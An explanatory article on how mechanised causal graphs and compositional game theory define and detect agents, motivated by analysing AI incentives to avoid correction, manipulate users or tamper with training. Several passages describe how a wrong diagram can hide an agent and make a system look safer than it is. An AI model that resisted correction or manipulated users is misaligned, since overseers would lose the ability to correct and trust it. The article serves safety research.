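# What counts as an agent in mechanised causal graphs and in compositional game theory

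## What are the two frameworks, and why does it matter where the agent is?

Mechanised causal graphs and compositional game theory are mathematical frameworks for describing systems in which something makes decisions. Mechanised causal graphs come from the study of cause and effect. An agent in this framework is a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can test for this. Compositional game theory comes from economics and from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. A player in compositional game theory is a part of the model, made up of a set of strategies and a rule for choosing among them, and is attached to a component that a modeller can join to others.

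It is not always obvious what the agent is. A household thermostat switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, much as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Had the engineers who designed the thermostat known that the heater cools, they would presumably have built the switch the other way round. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. The rules of compositional game theory allow the same house to be modelled with the thermostat as a player, or with the engineer as the player and the thermostat as a fixed component.

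This matters more for AI systems than for thermostats. Researchers want to know, preferably before training a system, whether it will have a reason to avoid correction, manipulate its users or interfere with its own learning. These worries motivate the theory of incentives in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The theory is applied to a diagram of the training setup, on which the analyst has already marked which variables are decisions, whose decisions they are, and which variables count as success. If the marks are wrong, the conclusions will be wrong too, however careful the reasoning. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, their summary for a general audience, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore ask how anyone knows that such a diagram is accurate.

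### Causal graphs, interventions and policies

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows running from direct causes to their effects. The running example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, X, is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility, U, of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

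An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Seeing the mouse in the left square is evidence that it chose left, but not if someone picked it up and put it there. A soft intervention instead changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value. For example, salting the ice makes the mouse slip less often.

Timing also matters. The mouse can adapt if it learns about the salt before it settles on a way of behaving, but not if the salt arrives unannounced afterwards. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency depends entirely on this distinction, which they take from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), then still forthcoming.

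A decision rule is a function from what the decision-maker observes to the action it takes. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its rule is "go right" or "go left" (or a weighted coin toss between them). A mouse that could smell the cheese might have the rule "go towards the smell". An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. This mouse makes one decision, so its policy is a single rule.

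To compare policies one computes expected utility, the average of the utilities that could result, each weighted by its probability:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that maximises expected utility goes right. Moving the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten swaps the two figures.

An influence diagram is a graph of this kind that shows decisions as squares, chance events as circles and utilities as diamonds. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value when it chooses. In the mouse example, D becomes a square, X a circle and U a diamond. When there are several agents, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to each agent, and Kenton and colleagues call the coloured diagram a game graph.

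### How a wrong diagram misleads

Analysts infer an agent's incentives from the arrows in the graph. For example, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it has a reason to influence that variable because doing so serves its utility. Such a variable has to lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The mouse's position is on such a path, so the mouse has a reason to control where it ends up.

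Now suppose the floor is dry, so the mouse always lands on the square it chose. An analyst who has only records of the mouse's behaviour could then draw one arrow from D to X and another from D to U, with no arrow from position to cheese. This diagram gives the same probabilities as the original under every policy. But it makes position a by-product of the choice, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mouse has no reason to control its position. *Agent Incentives* (2021) contains pairs of diagrams that likewise agree on every probability under every policy, though only the diagram that follows the full causal structure of the environment gets the incentives right. The analyst could tell the two diagrams apart by moving the mouse to the other square and checking whether it still finds the cheese, but not by collecting more records of the same kind.

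The dry-floor mistake concerns an arrow, but putting the agent in the wrong place can be just as misleading. A common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward) has two components, a critic that estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out, in private correspondence, that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as its only agent. In that graph, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to the critic's utility, which is the accuracy of its estimates. The analyst would then conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward.

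Kenton and colleagues report the objection and accept that this conclusion is false in any intuitive or practical sense. Their own method yields a diagram with two agents. This removes the false reassurance, but the incentive concept in question can't be applied to the new diagram because it covers only diagrams with a single agent. Still, for safety work, overlooking an agent is surely the more worrying error, because it makes a system look safer than it is.

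### Games, and games made of parts

With several decision-makers, what is best for one depends on what the others do. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

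A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given everyone else's strategies. Here defecting is the best response to a cooperator (3 rather than 2) and to a defector (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both players to defect.

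A model is compositional when one can work out the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts and how they fit together. Arithmetic is compositional in this sense, since the only thing one needs to know about 2 + 3 to evaluate (2 + 3) × 4 is its value. Programmers rely on the same property when they build large systems from functions that other people wrote.

Games are hard to treat this way, and Ghani and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. If a single decision-maker who wants the largest total makes both choices, they will choose mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, because it gives a total of 4 and the other outcomes give 3 or 2. If two people play the game repeatedly, there can be cooperative equilibria that don't exist in a single round. So the equilibria of the pieces aren't enough to determine the equilibria of the whole.

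Compositional game theory gets around this difficulty by describing each piece relative to a context, made up of the input the piece receives and the function that turns its output into a payoff. The description specifies which strategies are best responses in each possible context, including those that arise when a modeller joins the piece to others. In effect, a single payoff function represents the rest of the game, however complicated it is.

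### From influence diagrams to *Discovering Agents*

Researchers built the causal framework to take a system that nobody has labelled, run experiments on it, and produce a diagram of its agents. They built the compositional framework to assemble large games from small pieces of games. These histories explain much of what each framework assumes.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s as a compact way to write down one person's decision problem. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them to several people. In the paper's main example, Alice wants a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks it. She considers poisoning the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. To decide about the poison,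 Alice needs to know Bob's decision rule, because a doctor might save the tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because once he has seen the state of the tree, how it got that way makes no difference to its chances.

Koller and Milch call this one-sided dependence strategic relevance, and they test for it using only the shape of the graph. Their aim was faster computation. If *n* landowners are building along a road and each is affected only by near neighbours, the diagram grows in proportion to *n*, while the traditional game tree grows exponentially. The journal version, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003), shows how to use strategic relevance to break a large game into smaller interacting games and solve them in sequence. This method also handles games in parts, but it starts with the whole game, in which everybody's decisions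 are already labelled.

The statistician Philip Dawid came to influence diagrams from causal inference. In a 2002 article, he used them to mark which variables an experimenter can intervene on. In one of his models, each variable is paired with a parameter that fixes how the variable depends on its causes. According to Kenton and colleagues, Dawid acknowledges in the 2002 article that the parameters might be linked to one another but doesn't pursue the links. Dawid (2014) still recommended the general approach, describing it as a very small extension of ordinary statistical methods that is easier to grasp than its rivals.

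Kenton and colleagues look for agents in those links. In the mouse's case, an arrow runs from the slipperiness of the ice to the mouse's decision rule, because a mouse that knew the ice had changed might behave differently. No such arrow runs to the slipperiness, which doesn't depend on anyone's plans. A mechanised causal graph is a graph that shows the ordinary variables, these companions, and the arrows among the companions.

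Hammond and colleagues developed the same machinery to answer causal questions about games. They join Koller and Milch's diagrams to the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about prediction, intervention, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). An analyst can then ask, for instance, whether setting a variable to a certain value would raise one agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium of a game. In their models, as in Koller and Milch's, the modeller labels the decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues remove these labels and try to recover them by experiment.

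### From open games to players

Ghani and colleagues had in mind economic models too large for the standard tools of game theory. Their basic unit is the open game, a piece of a game with inputs and outputs. A modeller can join two open games end to end, so that one interaction follows another, or side by side, so that both happen at once. They knew this might look impossible, for the reasons the prisoner's dilemma illustrates, and they call the existence of such a theory somewhat surprising.

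The definition of an open game includes strategies and best responses but no explicit player. As a result, the 2016 theory equates the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players, with a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number as a payoff. Both games have four possible strategy profiles, and in each game a single profile is the best response whatever profile is being played. Ghani and colleagues point this out and attribute it to a technical shortcut, treating matching open games as the same game, which a more elaborate construction avoids.

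In 2021, two papers from the University of Strathclyde added players to open games. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, wanted to convert textbook game trees into open games. This was difficult because a game tree names a player at every branching point, while open games had no players. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, criticised open games for conflating agents with decisions, which causes problems when one person makes more than one decision in a game.

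Both papers separate an arena, which fixes what happens and who receives what, from the players. Each player has a selection function that picks acceptable strategies given the player's rewards. The modeller can then keep the two choices in the prisoner's dilemma unchanged and decide whether to assign them to two players or to one.

The work has since spread beyond economics. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) places compositional game theory within a general study of controlled processes that also includes deep learning and Bayesian inference.

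## How does a mechanised causal graph identify an agent?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm, for example, charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge something else.

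A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size, so its good fit is an accident. An observer who looked only at the result might still conclude that the rock was there to stop the water, because no other rock would stop it better.

Any definition that considers only what a system actually does has difficulty excluding the rock. Kenton and colleagues criticise one such definition, which Laurent Orseau and two colleagues put forward in 2018. It counts a system as an agent if assuming that the system has a goal makes its behaviour shorter to describe. This definition could wrongly count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple systems such as the mouse on the ice, whose whole policy is "go right", because no goal could make that description any shorter. One can still ask what the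 mouse would do if the cheese moved, but answering that requires moving the cheese or at least working out what would happen.

### Mechanisms as variables

The graph D → X → U doesn't show the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse lands on the side it chose, or the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. A structural causal model, the standard mathematical form of a causal graph, includes such numbers in its equations. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise.

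A mechanised structural causal model turns the settings of the equations into variables as well. Each ordinary, or object-level, variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its object-level causes. Kenton and colleagues write mechanism variables with a tilde, so the mouse's world has three:

- X̃, the slipperiness of the ice, which sets p
- Ũ, the placing of the cheese, which sets q
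- D̃, the mouse's decision rule

Arrows can run between object-level variables, from a mechanism to the variable it governs, and between mechanisms. Object-level arrows cannot form a loop, but arrows between mechanisms can, because in a game each player's best rule can depend on the other's.

### Interventions before and after the policy

Putting the mouse in the left square is an intervention on X and doesn't change how slippery the ice is. Moving the cheese permanently and letting the mouse find out is an intervention on Ũ. Hammond and colleagues call changes made after the policy is chosen post-policy interventions, and earlier ones pre-policy interventions. Their main observation is that interventions on object-level variables represent post-policy interventions, while interventions on mechanisms represent pre-policy ones.

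The difference can be large. In Hammond and colleagues' running example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm then sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's type, and decides whether to hire. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, the worker always goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

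Suppose a lottery with even odds now decides who goes to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates, and the worker's expected utility is 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. If the firm learns about the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it can infer that a degree no longer gives any information about the worker. Its best rule is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

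In this scheme, either every agent learns of a change or none does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend it to changes that only some agents can see, which could matter in practice because telling one part of a system about a change may not tell the rest. They also prove that an analyst can build any intervention from four operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one.

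### How a mouse could learn of a change

Kenton and colleagues imagine putting a mouse in the same three squares repeatedly, so that it can learn about the ice from experience. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing the ice or the cheese in every round and waiting until the mouse's behaviour settles. An intervention on an object-level variable changes only a single round after the behaviour has settled, so a mouse that learns only from earlier rounds can't adapt to it.

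Repetition also helps to answer an objection. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, commented on Kenton and colleagues' online summary that the definition works well once somebody has sorted the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come sorted. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, agreed that the method relies on the sorting, but replied that in a repeated game one can derive the sorting from the object-level variables alone.

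The derivation, in an appendix to *Discovering Agents*, uses a program that repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine, X, and receives a reward, U:

1. Draw two rounds, with variables X₁, U₁, X₂ and U₂ and a mechanism for each. The program learns, so its rule in round two, X̃₂, depends on which arm it picked and what it won in round one.
2. Remove X₁ and U₁ from the drawing. The machine's payout setting used to affect the later rule by way of the first reward. With that reward gone, a direct arrow runs from Ũ₁ to X̃₂.
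3. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Setting a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means observing it in round two.

The remaining graph has X → U and an arrow from Ũ, the payout setting, to X̃, the program's rule. This arrow between mechanisms is shorthand for a chain of ordinary events in which the program plays, wins or loses, and learns.

The sorting problem remains, however. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) In their version of the example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. One can draw this world with or without mechanism variables. The two drawings are essentially the same model, but the method of *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the one with mechanism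 variables.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their alternative uses ordinary causal graphs and scores how much better one predicts the mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. But the score covers only the conditions in which the mouse was observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call the main weakness of their measure. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour so far.

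### What the experiments on the mouse reveal

If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because it can either land on the right and find the cheese there or slip to the left and find it there. With the original numbers, this gives 0.70, as before. An experimenter can now vary one mechanism at a time.

| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
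|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

With the ice held at 0.75, moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left makes an informed mouse switch sides, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. With the cheese held at 0.9, the mouse also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. Training the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so there is no arrow from D̃ to the other mechanisms.

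Going right gives the mouse a chance of cheese that is higher by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) than going left, so right is the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. A change in p or q must therefore be large enough to cross one half before it can change the mouse's choice. Salting the ice until p = 0.95 raises the chance of cheese to 0.86, but right was already the better choice, so the mouse still goes right. An experimenter who tried only salt would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

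The arrows between mechanisms run opposite to the object-level arrows. The mouse's choice affects its position and then its meal, while the settings for the meal and the position affect how it chooses. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through a model of the future.

### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because its own position determines whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues find out which variables an agent values for their own sake by cutting variables off from their effects and checking whether the agent still responds.

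Each cut changes a mechanism so that a variable ignores its usual causes. The agent has to know about the cut, or it would keep acting as if the old connection held. In the mouse example, setting p = 0.5 cuts position off from choice, because the mouse is then equally likely to land on either side whatever it chose. Setting q = 0.5 likewise cuts the meal off from position.

An arrow from one mechanism, W̃, to another, Ṽ, is a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

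- Cut W off from everything it directly affects. Ṽ must still respond to changes in W̃. This shows that W matters for itself and not for what it leads to.
- Cut V off from everything it directly affects. Ṽ must now stop responding to W̃. This shows that V was adapting for the sake of its effects.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule passes both tests. The meal, U, affects nothing else in the model, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. If the experimenter sets p = 0.5, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands, so it has no reason to respond to the cheese and stops doing so.

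The arrow from the ice's mechanism disappears when the experimenter sets q = 0.5. Every position is then equally good, so the mouse ignores changes in the ice. The meal is therefore a utility, and position is only a means to it. If the mouse also liked the right-hand square because it was warm, it would still respond to the ice at q = 0.5, and position would count as a utility too.

Cutting V off from its effects rules out mechanisms that respond to a change without adapting to achieve anything. Suppose someone has wired the floor's cooling system to the cheese dispenser, so that moving the cheese also changes how slippery the ice is. There is now an arrow from Ũ to X̃, and it survives the cut on U, because U has no effects to remove. But the ice's slipperiness would still follow the dispenser even if the mouse's position made no difference to what it ate. The arrow is therefore not a terminal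 edge, and the floor doesn't have to count as an agent.

### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues turn all this into three algorithms. Algorithm 1 starts from the results of experiments and produces a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked:

1. Take any two variables, object-level or mechanism. Hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the pair and see whether the probabilities of the other change. If they do for any settings, draw an arrow from the variable that was varied to the one that responded.
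2. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables.
3. Check that the arrows are all of the permitted kinds and that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism. If not, stop, because the system is not a mechanised structural causal model.
4. Apply the two cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the ones that pass both as terminal edges.

Holding everything else fixed separates direct from indirect influence. In the job market, a change in what the firm gains from a good hire may well change the worker's plans, but only because the firm would hire differently. When the experimenter holds the firm's hiring rule fixed, the worker has no reason to respond, so there is no arrow from the firm's gain to the worker's plans. The procedure also works on graphs with loops, which many methods for finding causal graphs cannot handle. But it requires many experiments. Even the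 mouse example, with six variables, has 30 ordered pairs to test, of which seven turn out to have an arrow.

Algorithm 2 converts the result into a game graph and needs no further experiments:

1. For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility.
2. Label every other object-level variable a chance variable.
3. Give the same colour to all decisions and utilities that terminal edges link together, directly or through one another. Each colour is one agent.
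4. Remove the mechanisms and keep the object-level arrows.

In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃. So D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable and there is one agent, as in the influence diagram an analyst would have drawn by hand.

The job market example shows how the colouring works. The worker's rule depends on the firm's rule and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between the rules. Neither arrow is a terminal edge, because the worker stops caring how the firm hires once hiring has no consequences, and the firm likewise stops caring who goes to university. The terminal edges run from the worker's payoff to the worker's rule and from the firm's payoff to the firm's rule. These two edges share no node, so Algorithm 2 gives the worker one colour and the firm another.

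Algorithm 2 finds no agents in the example of the rock in the pipe. The experimenter can vary the width of the pipe, but the mechanism that sets the rock's size doesn't change in response. Since there are no arrows between mechanisms, there are no terminal edges, and the algorithm outputs an ordinary causal graph.

Algorithm 3 goes the other way, from a game graph to a mechanised causal graph. It needs no experiments either, because the analyst already knows which variables are decisions and utilities. The analyst adds a mechanism to every variable and then works out, for each decision, which mechanisms the agent would need to know about to choose well. For this step, Kenton and colleagues extend Koller and Milch's graphical test for strategic relevance from decisions to all variables. The analyst attaches an imaginary extra cause to a variable and checks whether, given the decision and what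 the agent observed, this cause could still carry information about the agent's later utilities. If so, an arrow runs from that variable's mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow is a terminal edge if the variable is one of the agent's own utilities and the decision can affect it without going through another of those utilities.

Under the assumptions discussed below, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original game graph. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose information. For example, a game graph cannot show that someone has wired the floor to the cheese dispenser, so the conversion drops the arrow for that wiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery of the original mechanised graph only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge.

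### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 states that if a system really is a game of a certain kind, then Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers its game graph exactly. There are five assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Draw a line from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of them. The lines must join all of that agent's decisions and utilities together, and must not join them to anyone else's.
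2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent takes it into account and chooses the rule with the highest expected utility, in every situation it could face.
3. An agent with several equally good rules picks between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, or not at all.

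The proof has to show that the method finds every real decision and utility, and no others, and assigns each one to the right agent.

A real decision can affect at least one of its agent's utilities, because each agent's decisions and utilities are connected. The experimenter controls every mechanism and can therefore make each variable on the path from the decision to that utility copy the one before. In the mouse's world this means setting p = 1 and q = 1, so that going right always brings cheese and going left never does. The mouse optimises, so it goes right. The experimenter then reverses the last link by setting q = 0, and the mouse goes left. The mouse's change of direction shows that there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃, and this arrow remains when U has no effect on any other variable.

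To show that this arrow is a terminal edge, the experimenter also has to cut the decision off from its effects. All the mouse's rules are then equally good, so it chooses among them by its fixed order of preference. It therefore keeps to the same side when the cheese moves, and passes the test. Without a fixed order, the mouse might switch sides whenever the cheese moved. It would then fail, because it would seem to be responding to the cheese for no purpose.

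False decisions are impossible under the fourth assumption, because only decisions have incoming terminal edges. False utilities are impossible because the mechanism of a variable that isn't a utility can't have an outgoing terminal edge. Such an edge would have to lead to a decision rule, and the agent would change that rule only if the mechanism affected its expected utility. It can't, because the variable isn't itself a utility and the experimenter has cut it off from everything it affects.

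Finally, the terminal edges are exactly the lines between decisions and utilities in the first assumption, with their direction reversed. Those lines connect each agent's variables to one another and to no other agent's, so each agent's variables share a colour that no other agent's have.

The theorem assumes that the system is already a game with definite decisions and utilities, and that only the decisions adapt in the relevant way. Under these assumptions, experiments can recover the labels. An analyst can use this result to check a diagram, but it isn't an argument that agency consists in adapting. The case for that claim rests on examples such as the firm and the rock.

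Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the one most likely to exclude cases of interest. It fails, for example, when agents share a utility or when an agent's decision has no effect on its own utility. Suppose that Red's choice affects only Blue's payoff, while Blue's choice affects both payoffs. If Blue knows Red's rule, Red could still gain by adopting a rule that gives Blue a reason to behave differently. But the theorem's assumptions rule out such strategising, and Algorithm 2 labels Red's decision and payoff as chance variables. The method would overlook an agent that gets what it wants purely through other agents' expectations of it. This seems a serious gap for safety work, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to exploit such influence.

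### Finding decisions under weaker conditions

No real animal or AI system chooses perfectly after every possible change to its world, but Kenton and colleagues need much less to guarantee that Algorithm 2 finds a given decision. The model must include the agent's utility, or at least a variable on the path from the decision to the utility. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter which policy is best, and must make them in a way that lets the agent's policy respond.

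Each condition corresponds to a way of missing an agent. An experimenter who only salts the ice never alters which policy is best. One who moves the cheese for a single round gives the mouse no chance to learn. And if the model contains the mouse's choice but neither its position nor its meal, there is nothing for the choice to respond to. (If the model has the position but not the meal, Algorithm 2 will find the decision but label position as the utility, one of several ways in which the labels depend on the choice of variables.)

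Under these weaker conditions, false positives are possible. For example, a mouse that broke ties based on the state of the ice might keep responding to the ice after its position had stopped mattering, and the method could then misclassify position as a utility. Without the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, the method could also misclassify other variables as decisions. So a negative result from well-designed experiments is good evidence that a variable isn't a decision, but a positive result needs further checking.

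### Why agents break the independence of mechanisms

Causality researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one mechanism doesn't change any other, and knowing one provides no information about any other. In a standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the physical law that links altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere.

The mouse violates both parts of the assumption. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule. Someone who sees that an experienced mouse always goes right can also infer that p and q are on the same side of one half, without looking at the ice or the cheese. Hammond and colleagues remark that game-theoretic models generally violate the assumption, since players choose their rules based on the game and one another's rules.

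The assumption fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that affects such a rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that the many machine learning methods that depend on it may go wrong on data about people, or on data from reinforcement learning systems that are still in training. They hope researchers can use Algorithm 1 to find where mechanisms depend on one another, and so apply those methods only where they are valid. Their own theorem still uses a weak version of the assumption, under which mechanisms can affect one another but only decisions can have incoming terminal edges.

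*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a more recent version of the definition, which relies heavily on how mechanisms respond to one another. It starts with a utility function and a standard of rationality, usually best response. A mechanism variable is an agent relative to these if, for every setting of the other mechanisms, it takes a value that the standard allows. The paper treats utilities as functions of the variables rather than as variables in the graph. Otherwise, if one agent wanted as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wanted as few as possible, the graph would need two utility variables that were related logically rather than causally.

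Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this makes everything an agent. If a utility function gives the same value to every outcome, then any behaviour is a best response to it, so the rock counts as an agent that is indifferent to everything. Describing the rock this way produces no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which includes the mouse but excludes the rock.

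But the requirement is looser than the cutting tests in *Discovering Agents*. The floor that someone has wired to the cheese dispenser meets it. The floor's slipperiness changes when the cheese moves, and any change is a best response to a constant utility, so under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition as written, the floor is a non-trivial agent relative to that utility. The test that cuts a variable off from its effects rules the floor out, because the slipperiness would still change even if it had no effects.

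## How does compositional game theory represent a player?

A player in compositional game theory consists of a set of strategies, a set of rewards and a selection function, which takes a function from strategies to rewards and returns the strategies the player would accept. This definition builds on the open games of 2016, which had no players.

### The open game of 2016

An open game has four connections to its surroundings. It takes in an observation x and puts out a move y. It then takes in a payoff r for that move and hands back a value s to whatever came before it. Ghani and colleagues define an open game by four items:

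- a set of strategy profiles σ, where a profile usually contains one strategy for each decision inside the piece
- a play function P, which turns a profile and an observation into a move, so that P(σ, x) = y
- a coplay function C, which turns a profile, an observation and a payoff into the value handed back, so that C(σ, x, r) = s
- a best-response relation, which specifies for every context which profiles are best responses to which

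They call the value s coutility and explain it with an example. Someone gives money to a friend who knows about champagne and asks for a bottle. The friend goes out, buys one and brings it back. The friend's coplay function turns whatever happened on that trip into what the giver receives. The coutility of one piece is thus the payoff of the piece before it.

For each strategy profile, play and coplay together form a lens, a pair of functions in which one carries information forward and the other carries feedback backward. *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, traces its lenses to database theory. There, the forward function extracts part of a database for a user to view and edit, and the backward function combines the original data with the edited part to return the updated database. In a game, the forward function produces a move and the backward function passes on the consequences.

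A context is a pair (x, k), where the observation x summarises the past and the function k, from moves to payoffs, summarises the future. The simplest open game that involves a choice is a single decision. Its strategies are functions from observations to moves, and it passes no value back to earlier games. A strategy σ′ is a best response in the context (x, k) if the move σ′(x) maximises k.

The mouse on the ice has two strategies, left and right, and its payoff function is k(right) = 0.70 and k(left) = 0.30. Going right is the best response, whichever strategy the mouse started with. An equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself, so going right is the only equilibrium. An ordinary expected utility calculation gives the same answer. The modeller has to calculate the payoffs beforehand because the 2016 theory has no chance events, and the ice and the cheese don't appear separately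 in the model.

All the other basic pieces have exactly one strategy, which is acceptable in every context. Some of them compute a function. Others, called counits, take a value moving forward, such as an amount of money, and send it back as the payoff that an earlier decision-maker was reasoning about. No piece does the reverse and turns a future payoff into something a player can observe now. Ghani and colleagues connect this to how game theory treats looking forward and looking back differently.

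### Joining games end to end and side by side

Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent sees what the firm did and then chooses between a price war and sharing the market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and they share, each gets 1. If it enters and the incumbent chooses a price war, the firm gets −1 and the incumbent gets 0.

To join an open game H to the end of an open game G, the modeller pairs their strategies, feeds G's move to H as an observation, and feeds H's coutility to G as a payoff. Each piece then needs a context of its own. If the current strategies are σ in G and τ in H, these contexts are:

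- for H, the observation P_G(σ, x) and the original payoff function k
- for G, the original observation x and a new payoff function, k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))

In the formula for k′, H replies to G's move y with P_H(τ, y). The function k gives the payoff for that reply, and H's coplay function turns the payoff into what G receives. A new pair of strategies is a best response to the old pair if each new strategy is a best response in the context of its own piece.

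In the example, G is the entrant's decision and H is everything after it. If the incumbent's strategy is to start a price war whenever the firm enters, then k′(enter) = −1 and k′(stay out) = 0, so the entrant does best to stay out. If the incumbent would share instead, k′(enter) = 1 and the entrant should enter. These two values of k′ are all the entrant needs to know about the incumbent's strategy, and two values would still be enough if ten more firms moved afterwards.

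In one of these equilibria, the firm stays out because the incumbent would start a price war. The incumbent's strategy passes the test because, once the firm has stayed out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it had planned. But if the firm entered, a price war would give the incumbent 0 and sharing would give it 1, so the threat is empty. Many game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must also be best after moves that nobody makes. Bolt and colleagues point out that composing open games yields plain Nash equilibria, and that capturing the subgame-perfect ones requires an additional operator.

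Joining two games side by side is simpler. Each game gets a payoff function that holds the other game's move fixed and keeps only its own share of the payoff. If the second game's strategy produces the move y₂, the first game's payoff function is k₁(y₁), the first component of k(y₁, y₂).

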